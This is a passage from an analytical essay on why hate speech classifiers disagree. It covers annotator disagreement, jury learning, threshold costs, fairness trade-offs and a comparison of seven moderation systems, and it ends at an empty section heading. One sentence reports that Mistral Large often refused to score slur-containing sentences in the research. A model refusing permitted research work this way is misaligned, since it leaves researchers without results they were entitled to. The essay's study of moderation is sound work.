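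Disagreement also limits how well any classifier can do. If a large group of annotators is unanimous on 70 texts out of 100 and splits 60 to 40 on the other 30, the best single set of labels follows the majority every time. A randomly chosen annotator will agree with those labels on all 70 unanimous texts and, on average, on 18 of the 30 contested ones, which makes 88%. Better software can't raise that figure as long as everyone gets the same answer. The 88% is also an average, and agreement can vary widely between annotators. If the same 40% of people dissent on every contested text, the classifier matches their views on only 70% of the texts, while it matches the majority's views on all of them.

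A developer who tests the classifier against majority labels will not see this disagreement, because a classifier that reproduces the majority's answers scores 100%. Gordon and colleagues show the effect in toxicity detection using ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Performance fell from 0.95, which looks like a nearly solved problem, to 0.73 once the dissenting labels counted. The numbers may differ for hate speech.

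### Who disagrees

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that disagreement among annotators is related to their beliefs. Developers therefore can't count on hiring more annotators to cancel out the errors, as they could if people disagreed at random. The researchers asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and answer questions about their attitudes. Some of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people without using slurs, such as one asking why there was no white history month.

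People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated those posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). People who thought that hate speech harms its targets rated the posts as more racist (0.53), while conservatives (−0.44) and people who valued the freedom to offend (−0.47) rated them as less racist. The annotator's own race made less difference, with Black annotators rating the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white annotators at 3.59. A developer who balances a team of annotators by race alone could therefore still get a lopsided set of opinions.

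The largest of these correlations is partly circular. The scale of racist beliefs measures attitudes such as denial that racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it is unlikely to call a complaint about white history month racist. Even so, a developer's labels still depend on who signed up for the work. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, had similar but weaker results. It also compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale and at 0.17 with those of people low on it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is only suggestive.

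Nationality also affects how people label posts. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts. Five people from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled every post, and the majority in each country decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, but this well-known figure makes nationality seem to matter more than it does.

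However, small panels disagree even when their members come from the same place, so Lee and colleagues also drew random panels of five from all the countries combined. These panels agreed with one another on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 83.7% for Britain and Australia to 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa. The statistical tests leave little doubt that country has an effect, but most of the disagreement would exist without it. Annotators in the same country did not agree well either, although all had read the UN's definition of hate speech and some examples before they began.

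Similar differences appear when people judge AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings from a diverse group of people and found that Black raters' judgments of bias were closer to those of raters applying a policy than other groups' judgments were.

### Mistakes, missing knowledge and values

People who label a text differently often do not hold different views about it, although the calculation of the 88% ceiling assumed that they do. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" to mean disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, which better procedures can usually fix.

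In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, annotators reviewed and categorized their disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, meaning that each annotator accepted the other's reading of the comment and the instructions as valid.

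Annotators for another dataset, HateXplain, were asked to highlight the words that justified their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) measured how far these highlights overlapped by dividing the number of words both people marked by the number either marked. The average was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, which is no real difference. Careless readers would be unlikely to pick out the same words so often. The result does not rule out ignorance, because two people can highlight the same slur even if only one knows its history.

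In the CREHate dataset, a post using a slur for Aboriginal people counted as hateful in Australia, Britain and South Africa but not in Singapore or the United States, where many annotators had probably never seen the word. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts whose labels differed between countries. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, which included annotators' opinions on divisive issues.

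Training can make annotators more careful and teach an American what an Australian slur means, but it cannot settle whether a country that admits fewer immigrants is being prudent or cruel. An annotator's answer to that question may affect how "a flood of migrants" sounds to them. A developer can still train annotators to apply the company's answer instead of their own.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

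Hiring annotators from every relevant group is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried asking language models to label posts as members of those groups would. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that two older models labelled a post differently when the prompt named a country, described a person to imitate or stated what percentage of people had already called the post hateful. Sensitivity to that percentage is a weakness, because a group of users could sway such a model by flagging a post in large numbers.

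Asking a model to adopt a personality can change its answers without making them more like those of people with that personality. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked 293 people at a university to label 20 tweets and give their Myers-Briggs type, a popular but scientifically weak way of sorting people into sixteen personalities. They then told four small open models to adopt each personality. People of different types labelled the tweets fairly similarly, but in one model, two personas that differed in a single trait disagreed on 63% of about 20,600 tweets. Among people, "feeling" types generally called more tweets hateful than "thinking" types did, whereas in the models the "thinking" personas tended to lean more towards that label. With an average of about eighteen people per type, the human results are rough, but sampling error is unlikely to explain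 a contrast this large.

A model can also predict how a group would judge a comment, instead of answering as a member of that group. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, tested both methods on three open models, using a dataset of comments labelled mainly by Americans who had given details about themselves. The table shows agreement (kappa) between pairs of groups. If a model simulated the groups well, its figures would be close to those for people.

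| Groups compared | Real people | Nemo, playing each group | Llama 3.1, playing each group | Llama 3.1, predicting each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Christians and atheists | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberals and conservatives | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The labels Llama gave when playing a Christian and when playing an atheist disagreed far more than those of real Christians and atheists. Its predictions of what men and women would say agreed more than the real labels do. Prediction still brought it closer to the real labels than role-play. Its kappa with women's labels was 0.17 when it played a man and 0.44 when it was asked what women would think. Nemo's level of disagreement looks the most realistic on gender and religion, but in a separate comparison its personas matched people's labels no better than chance. Two simulated groups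 can therefore disagree about as often as the real groups do even if neither resembles the group it represents.

The human figures in the table also look somewhat better than they should, because Piot and Parapar left out every "unsure" label. The political comparison rests on only 96 comments. In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) found that removing the middle category from the same dataset cut the median amount of disagreement to 7.7% of its former level. They also tested whether knowing an annotator's demographic details helps a model predict that person's labels. Adding the details to a prompt made predictions worse in five out of six tests. Models trained on the details gained less than one point out of 100 on the hate speech data, although some gained more on a smaller dataset about offensiveness. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses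 in Subjective Tasks* (2026) concludes more bluntly that personas fail for the groups they are supposed to represent, such as people over 50.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for using models, though on the easier task of estimating a group's average view. At least 50 members of a group had said whether they found each of 120 comments toxic, and a model had to estimate the percentage who did. For women's judgments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

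A single person's yes or no is a very poor estimate of a percentage. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the average squared error from asking one woman is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Asking four reduces it to 0.06. A model that is off by 25 percentage points, which is a large error, has a squared error of 0.0625 and so does about as well as asking four women. Amin and colleagues found that accuracy was worse for smaller and more narrowly defined groups. Letting models reason at length often made their estimates worse, because they shifted from estimating what people would say to applying their own standard.

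Their result somewhat weakens premise 2, because a model that has learned a group's opinions from its general training data can draw a boundary that nobody labelled or wrote down. But somebody still has to choose which group to ask about and at what percentage to block a text. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes settings the people affected may need to take part themselves, however good the estimates are.

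### Writing stricter guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide at the start how to handle disagreement. Under the prescriptive approach, annotators apply the one view stated in the guidelines, whatever they personally think. Under the descriptive approach, they give their own opinions and the dataset keeps the differences, much as a survey would.

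In one experiment, researchers divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two people, depended heavily on the instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
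| Apply the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, which strongly supports the view that the problem is one of management. The short definition did not reduce disagreement. Annotators who had it disagreed about much the same tweets as people giving their personal opinions, which suggests that they were giving personal opinions too. A company that wants consistent labels therefore needs guidelines much more detailed than its public policy.

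Long guidelines do not always work this well. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, notes that low agreement on German hate speech is common even with detailed guidelines. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that no guidelines can cover every case, so annotators have to use their own judgment for the rest.

High agreement also doesn't show that the guidelines are right. If a company told its annotators to label every text containing a swear word as hateful, they would agree almost perfectly, but the resulting classifier would be useless. Two companies could give their annotators opposite instructions on whether flood metaphors dehumanise immigrants, and both could reach a kappa of 0.78. Their classifiers would still contradict each other, because the people who wrote the guidelines had decided the question differently.

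That is still better than a majority vote among strangers. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines make the chosen view visible, so people can examine and challenge it. But people can only do this if they have access to the guidelines. Facebook's moderators worked from a 300-page document that became public in 2021 through a whistleblower.

### Keeping the disagreement

Researchers who favour the descriptive approach often call it perspectivism. They keep every annotator's answer and train models to predict the spread of opinion, for example that 60% of people would call a text hateful. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions between research teams, called shared tasks, that score models on how closely their predicted spread matches the real one. Such a model avoids the 88% ceiling because it no longer has to predict a single label for each text. But a chatbot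 asked for a joke must either write it or refuse, so its developer needs a rule for turning the percentage into a decision.

Gordon and colleagues' jury learning makes that rule explicit. Their software learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new text, much as a film site predicts what a customer will like. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women. The software draws annotators who match, predicts their labels and averages them. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median result.

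The composition of the jury can decide the outcome. Suppose 70% of women and 40% of men would call a joke hateful. On a jury of six women and six men, the expected share of votes for "hateful" is 55%, so the joke is labeled hateful by majority. With three women and nine men, the expected share falls to 47.5%, short of a majority.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset's pool of annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of the comments, which is direct evidence for premise 2 because only the choice of whose opinions counted had changed. The other 86% of verdicts stayed the same, which fits the idea of a large agreed core.

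The moderators had good reasons for their choices, because women and minorities receive much of the abuse online and know more about it. But someone else could argue for a jury that mirrors the general population, or one drawn only from the group a text is about, and the software cannot choose between them. Sap and colleagues' results on belief and race suggest that group membership is also an imperfect guide to a person's views. The pool of possible jurors is limited too. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion on a single text would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators, and most datasets have far fewer.

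Because a chatbot talks to one person at a time, it could let each user choose the jury, an option a social network lacks. People who disagree about flood metaphors could then get different answers. This might work well for mild jokes and harsh political language. But the people a joke is about are usually not in the conversation, and a user who despises them could choose a jury that shares that contempt. The developer would have to limit which juries users may choose, and would therefore again be deciding what counts as hate speech.

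## Classifiers: why the same sentence gets different verdicts

Once a developer has decided whose labels to use, it still needs a classifier to apply them to new text, and classifiers make mistakes. Premise 3 holds that some errors will remain and that deciding how to distribute them is a value judgement. Disagreement between classifiers is easy to find. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used classifiers on a large set of labelled texts. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a tweeted joke about seeing a woman park well for the first time, but Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma did not. Only ShieldGemma flagged a tweet expressing distrust of female football commentators. Human annotators had labelled both tweets sexist.

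Some of these verdicts may be errors that better engineering would remove. But classifiers can also differ because their developers chose different thresholds or definitions, and engineering cannot show which choice is right.

### From a text to a verdict

A developer gives ShieldGemma a text and a written policy and asks whether the text violates the policy. Like any language model, ShieldGemma assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The developer picks the threshold, so this text counts as a violation at 0.5 but not at 0.8.

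Other tools expose less of this process. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) point out that OpenAI's moderation tool returns a score for each category, such as hate or harassment, but OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds it uses to flag content. Llama Guard 3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and the category of any violation.

A score is easiest to use if it is calibrated, meaning that about 75% of texts scoring 0.75 are violations. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the scores of Perspective, the toxicity detector, are not calibrated to any real-world quantity. Its developers adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean only about a 4% chance on a forum where one comment in a hundred is toxic. Yet researchers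 have often treated everything above some cut-off, such as 0.7, as toxic, frequently without reporting the cut-off.

### What a threshold costs

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives a chatbot's answer a probability *p* of being hateful. Blocking the answer does harm only if it was acceptable, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of one false positive. The expected cost of showing the answer is p × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of one false negative. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

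p × c_FN ≥ (1 − p) × c_FP

which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

A developer who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block should set the threshold at 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. A developer who thinks a wrongful block is four times as bad as a miss should set it at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If both use the same classifier and it gives an answer a 50% chance of being hateful, the first developer blocks the answer and the second shows it.

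Researchers can measure some of what goes into the two costs, such as how many users leave after a needless refusal or how distressed people are by a slur, but somebody still has to decide how much distress outweighs refusing to write a novelist's scene. Criminal justice has faced the same problem for longer, with tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Under the cost rule, those estimates put the threshold from 0.28 down to about 0.06.

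The harm from a wrongful block also depends on what happens after the classifier flags something. If the user wanted a joke, the chatbot can write another one in a second or two, which favours a low threshold. A history teacher who wants a Nazi pamphlet translated gains nothing from a second attempt, because any accurate translation will contain the same hateful words. A company that uses one threshold for both requests will probably be too lenient with jokes or too strict with teachers. It may also want a lower threshold for calls to violence than for mild insults, since missing a call to violence is worse.

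### When hate is rare

Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are hateful. Its classifier has a recall of 95%, so it flags 950 of the hateful outputs and misses 50. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable outputs. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged outputs are hateful, so precision is about 9%.

If the company blocks everything the classifier flags, it blocks about 10.5 acceptable outputs for every hateful one it stops. This is worthwhile only if showing a hateful output is at least 10.5 times as bad as blocking an acceptable one. Some companies would accept that trade for a children's homework app and reject it for a writing tool.

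Better engineering can greatly improve these numbers. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 100 outputs instead of 9,990, and precision would rise to 90%. The developer would still have to set a threshold, but the choice would matter much less.

Classifiers for social media are far below that level. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* found that full automation failed in every language it covered. On one day in September 2022, an estimated 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. Even GPT-5.1, which gave a yes or no instead of a score, achieved high recall only with very low precision. Many of the false positives were rude tweets that did not target a protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of those in the top 0.5% of scores.

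The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets had scores in the top 3.2%. Roughly 95% of the tweets in that group would still have been acceptable, so the ranking is better suited to choosing tweets for human review than to automatic blocking. Annotators agreed only moderately on these tweets (a kappa of 0.50), so some of the measured errors may be cases on which people would also disagree.

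### Why the errors cannot be equal for every group

A company that tries to avoid favouring anyone by making its classifier equally accurate for texts about every group has to choose which kind of accuracy to equalise. Suppose 10% of the texts that mention group A are hateful, compared with 30% of those that mention group B, perhaps because group B attracts more abuse. For both groups, 80% of the texts the classifier flags are hateful, and it misses 20% of the hateful texts. It would still wrongly flag about 2% of the non-hateful texts that mention group A and about 9% of those that mention group B.

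| Per 1,000 texts mentioning the group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 100 | 300 |
| Hateful and flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Acceptable but flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Acceptable in total | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

An acceptable text about group B is almost four times as likely to be flagged as an acceptable text about group A. Many of those texts may come from members of group B writing about their own lives. A flag is equally likely to be correct for both groups, and the classifier misses the same share of hate against each, so the developer has not treated the groups differently in any obvious way.

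Chouldechova showed that this follows from an identity that holds for any classifier:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the group's base rate (the share of its texts that are hateful), PPV is precision, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the miss rate (the share of hateful texts that the classifier misses). If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

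The result came out of a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. COMPAS's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right about the numbers, which was possible because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

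Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They required calibration within each group, the same average score for hateful texts in both groups, and the same average score for non-hateful texts in both groups. All three are possible together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies regardless of how the scores are produced, so a company that replaced its classifier with human reviewers would face the same conflict.

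Separate thresholds for each group can equalise the error rates, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but then precision differs. If group B had group A's false positive rate of 2.2% and the same miss rate of 20%, a flag would be right 94% of the time for group B and 80% of the time for group A. Two texts with the same score could also receive different verdicts because of the group they mention, which some people will find unfair in itself. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all. A developer has to give up one kind of equality, and the mathematics does not determine which one.

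This is good support for premise 3, though its practical importance depends on how many errors the classifier makes. If precision rose to 0.99 and the miss rate fell to 1%, the false positive rates in the example would be 0.11% and 0.43%. Acceptable texts about group B would still be flagged about four times as often, but few people on either side would notice.

The theorem also does not justify every gap between groups. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, tested on HateBenchSet, had 94.7% precision and 85.1% recall for texts about religion, but 84.4% and 73.0% for texts about sexuality. No mathematical identity requires the classifier both to miss more of the hate about sexuality and to be wrong more often when it flags such texts. Better training could probably narrow both gaps.

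### Seven systems and 1.3 million sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is the first large-scale comparison of how moderation systems judge identical sentences about different groups. It covers seven systems: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, DeepSeek V3, Perspective, and the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral. An endpoint is a service that receives text from a customer's software and returns scores.

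The researchers built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, including 958,500 hateful ones. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, such as "are a plague on society". Most also contained a call for hostility or violence. The groups included Muslims, blind people, Ivy League students, anti-vaxxers and Nazis, and some appeared under slurs as well as neutral names. The phrases were the same for every group, so differences between groups could not come from the wording around the name.

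On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Scores were more consistent for sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender than for those about education, class or special interests. This fits the idea of an agreed core, since most definitions protect the first three categories.

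The averages for two groups show that a large part of the disagreement may be about definitions.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | not stated |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

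The scores for "woke people" differ by as much as 0.526, but this is not necessarily a malfunction. OpenAI's definition of hate covers religion and does not mention political outlook, so its endpoint may be following the company's policy when it scores attacks on Christians much higher than attacks on "woke people". Mistral's endpoint scores attacks on the two groups almost alike. A customer who wants protection for political groups would prefer Mistral's endpoint, while one who wants to allow rude political argument would prefer OpenAI's.

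Positive sentences containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people", produced even larger differences. For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's scores apparently depended more on the slur, and OpenAI's more on the friendly sentiment. A reader who has just seen a stranger use the slur would probably agree with Claude's scores, while someone who uses the word affectionately among friends might agree with OpenAI's. The sentence alone does not show which situation applies.

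For positive sentences without slurs, most systems' scores averaged below 0.02, but scores from Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members and white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave 0.03 and 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes discuss Mistral's high scores under false positives, but many people would say that calling Klan members great people is hateful. On that view OpenAI's endpoint made the mistake, so counting the errors requires deciding which sentences are hateful.

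These scores need to be compared with care because they do not share a common scale. The researchers asked the four language models for a rating from 1 to 10, where 5 meant moderate hate speech, whereas an endpoint's score of 0.5 means moderate confidence that the text is hate speech at all. A language model could therefore give a mild insult a low rating even with high confidence that it was hateful. The thresholds for classifying text as hate speech also differed. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that OpenAI's endpoint flagged text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629, so only OpenAI's would flag text that scored 0.5 on both. Among the language models, the threshold even varied with the group a sentence mentioned.

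The templates leave out most of what makes real hate speech hard to classify, including sarcasm, coded language and earlier messages in a conversation. All the sentences were in English. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, which makes its results less reliable. The models date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. The researchers had no human judgments of the sentences, so they measured disagreement rather than accuracy. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the researchers have been working on a comparison with human perceptions.

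In the main experiment, the language models received no definition of hate speech, but that does not seem to fully explain why they disagreed. The researchers had first tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, and some of those prompts included a definition. Each model's answers barely changed from prompt to prompt, while the differences between models remained substantial. The definitions were evidently not enough to override whatever each model had learned in training.

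### Would better models agree?

Better calibration in newer models could close some of these gaps, but not all. If every score meant the same probability, Perspective's 0.514 and Mistral's 0.943 would no longer differ merely because of their scales. But developers calibrate classifiers against labels. If OpenAI's labels mark insults to "woke people" as acceptable and Mistral's mark them as hateful, the two classifiers will still give those insults different scores, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

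*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) gives the sceptic better evidence. Working at the networking company Cisco, Berlin and Swanda wrote detailed definitions of three categories, including hate speech, with rulings on difficult cases, and had several language models label real ChatGPT conversations. With a one-paragraph definition, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With the detailed definitions, disagreement between the best models fell below 3 per 1,000. In a separate test on hate speech, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did not all agree on 13.5 conversations per 1,000, compared with 23 for three human annotators using the same definition.

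As with human annotators, high agreement means less when hate is rare. If only 3 conversations in 1,000 were hateful, two models could give opposite verdicts on all of them and still agree 99.7% of the time. The improvement over the short definitions is still real. Much of the inconsistency between systems probably comes from vague instructions, and Berlin and Swanda removed that vagueness by settling contested questions in advance. Their sources disagreed, for example, on whether criticising a public figure's work counts as harassment, so people at the company debated such points and wrote down an answer.

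Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four more recent models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. On HateCheck, the test suite covering seven protected groups, all four scored above 0.95 for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on hateful and acceptable texts. They also examined 325 hateful sentence templates in which only the name of the group changed. Swapping the name changed the verdict in 10.5% of templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

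Most of the problems involved sentences about women. Hy4's miss rate for hateful sentences about women was 8.3 percentage points higher than for the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. When prompted for explanations, the models tended to describe "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same words about another group as an attack on that group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, but this pattern appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 got wrong for women.

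Adding HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. It also made one model miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition does not mention. Still, MiniMax's result suggests that developers can nearly eliminate this kind of inconsistency. Few people would defend a classifier that accidentally protects women less than other groups, so the inconsistency is a fault and gives premise 3 little support.

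A classifier's verdicts can also change without any announcement when its developer updates it. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark also changed, although the models' answers were the same. Perspective's developer, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, had retrained it without giving users a way to keep the old version. The service is still running, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to rerun an old test to check whether a verdict differed because of the text or the version of Perspective. OpenAI's moderation endpoint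 has a similar weakness, because the company can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest".

Agreement between newer models would not by itself show that they were right. In Wang and Song's test, all four models made the same mistake 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models tended to label as hate speech. Under HateCheck's definition, such abuse is hate speech only if it targets a protected group. A company that took a majority vote of the four models would get very consistent verdicts on these insults, but it would still need to decide whether its hate speech rule should cover them.

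## Meaning that is not in the words: speaker, context, code and language

A company that has decided exactly what its hate speech rule covers can still misjudge a sentence, because the sentence may not contain the facts the rule depends on. "I can't believe they let you people in here" is a joke when a football fan says it to friends who support the other team, but it is probably hateful when a stranger in a restaurant says it to a Black family. Under Premise 4, some of the facts that make words hateful are not in the text. Here, the missing facts are who is speaking and to whom.

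Missing context does not explain every moderation failure, because classifiers also misjudge sentences that contain everything a reader needs. Better training can fix those errors. So for each kind of hard case, it matters which fact the system lacked and whether a chatbot could have learned it.

### Quoting hate in order to discuss or condemn it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A man who shouts a slur at his neighbour uses it, while a pupil who asks where the slur comes from only mentions it. The two cases differ in why the word appears, and the pupil's reason is clear from the question.

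Some models still confuse the two. *Qualitative analysis*, part of a small postgraduate project, compares how students, crowd workers, Claude and Grok labelled social media posts. One post accused someone of working with neo-Nazis on a documentary about a conspiracy theory. Both students and two of the three crowd workers labelled it normal, but Grok labelled it hate speech against Jews. The students picked the posts that caused the most disagreement, so their examples don't show how common such errors are.

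Counter-speech, which answers or condemns hate, often has to quote it. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and several complained that moderation systems flagged people for calling out abuse. The resulting test suite has 29 functional tests, each checking one ability with a set of short sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain acceptable ones that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" in contrast to "I hate immigrants". The table shows how often two commercial systems of the time were right.

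| What the sentences do | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Express open hatred of a group | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Threaten a group directly | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Reject hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Condemn hate while quoting it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Use a reclaimed slur | 28.4% | 18.5% |

SiftNinja did well on counter-speech only because it flagged so little overall. Perspective caught nearly all the open hatred, but it also flagged more than 80% of the sentences that condemned hatred. The words of "No immigrant deserves to die" are enough to make its meaning clear, so these errors do not support premise 4. The recent models in Wang and Song's test could not have done so well on HateCheck if they had failed on counter-speech as often as Perspective did, so the errors were also fixable.

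When someone reposts an insult without comment to expose its author, the post doesn't show why they shared it. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* quotes Instagram rules that allowed users to share hate speech to challenge it but asked them to make that intention clear. Intent is easier to identify in a chatbot conversation than on Instagram, because people usually tell a chatbot what they want. For example, a user who pastes in an abusive message and asks how to reply has explained why the abuse is there.

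### Who is speaking

The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on whether the speaker belongs to the group it targets, and often on how well the speaker knows the listener, which the word itself doesn't show. In one post from the students' project, someone taking out their braids complained about the job using a term often used to insult poor Black neighbourhoods. The students concluded from the type of braid that the writer was Black and making a self-deprecating joke. The models labelled such posts offensive.

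The students were probably right, but they were guessing from the same text the models had, helped by knowing more about hairstyles. A model could learn to make the same inference, and it would sometimes be wrong, as people are. Many posts contain no clue like the braids, so neither people nor models have a basis for guessing.

A chatbot cannot confirm a user's identity beyond what the user says, and it does not itself belong to any group that might reclaim a slur. If a gay comedian asks for help with a routine built around a reclaimed slur, the comedian will perform the routine, but the chatbot will have written the word. A company could reasonably allow this or decide that its product should never write the word, even if it were certain that the comedian is gay.

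Dialect is different because it is visible in the text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2019 finding by Maarten Sap and others that surface features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than those of what they called White-aligned English. A sentence can be friendly in one variety of English and look aggressive to someone who knows only another. A system that misreads such a sentence needs better training, not information about the speaker.

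In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model changes its verdict on a text when it receives a signal about the speaker. They added either dialect features or a phrase stating the speaker's linguistic identity. The experiment covered five identities, three large language models and one smaller model. Dialect features changed more verdicts than explicit statements did. The share of changed verdicts also varied with ethnicity and was lower for larger models.

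It is worrying that dialect has more effect than an open statement of identity, since users rarely choose their dialect to make a point. But a count of changed verdicts includes both good and bad changes. The speaker's ethnicity should not affect the verdict on a call to deport all Muslims, though it arguably should affect the verdict on a reclaimed slur. A system that ignored the speaker would change no verdicts in such a test and would still get reclaimed slurs wrong.

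### What five commercial filters got wrong

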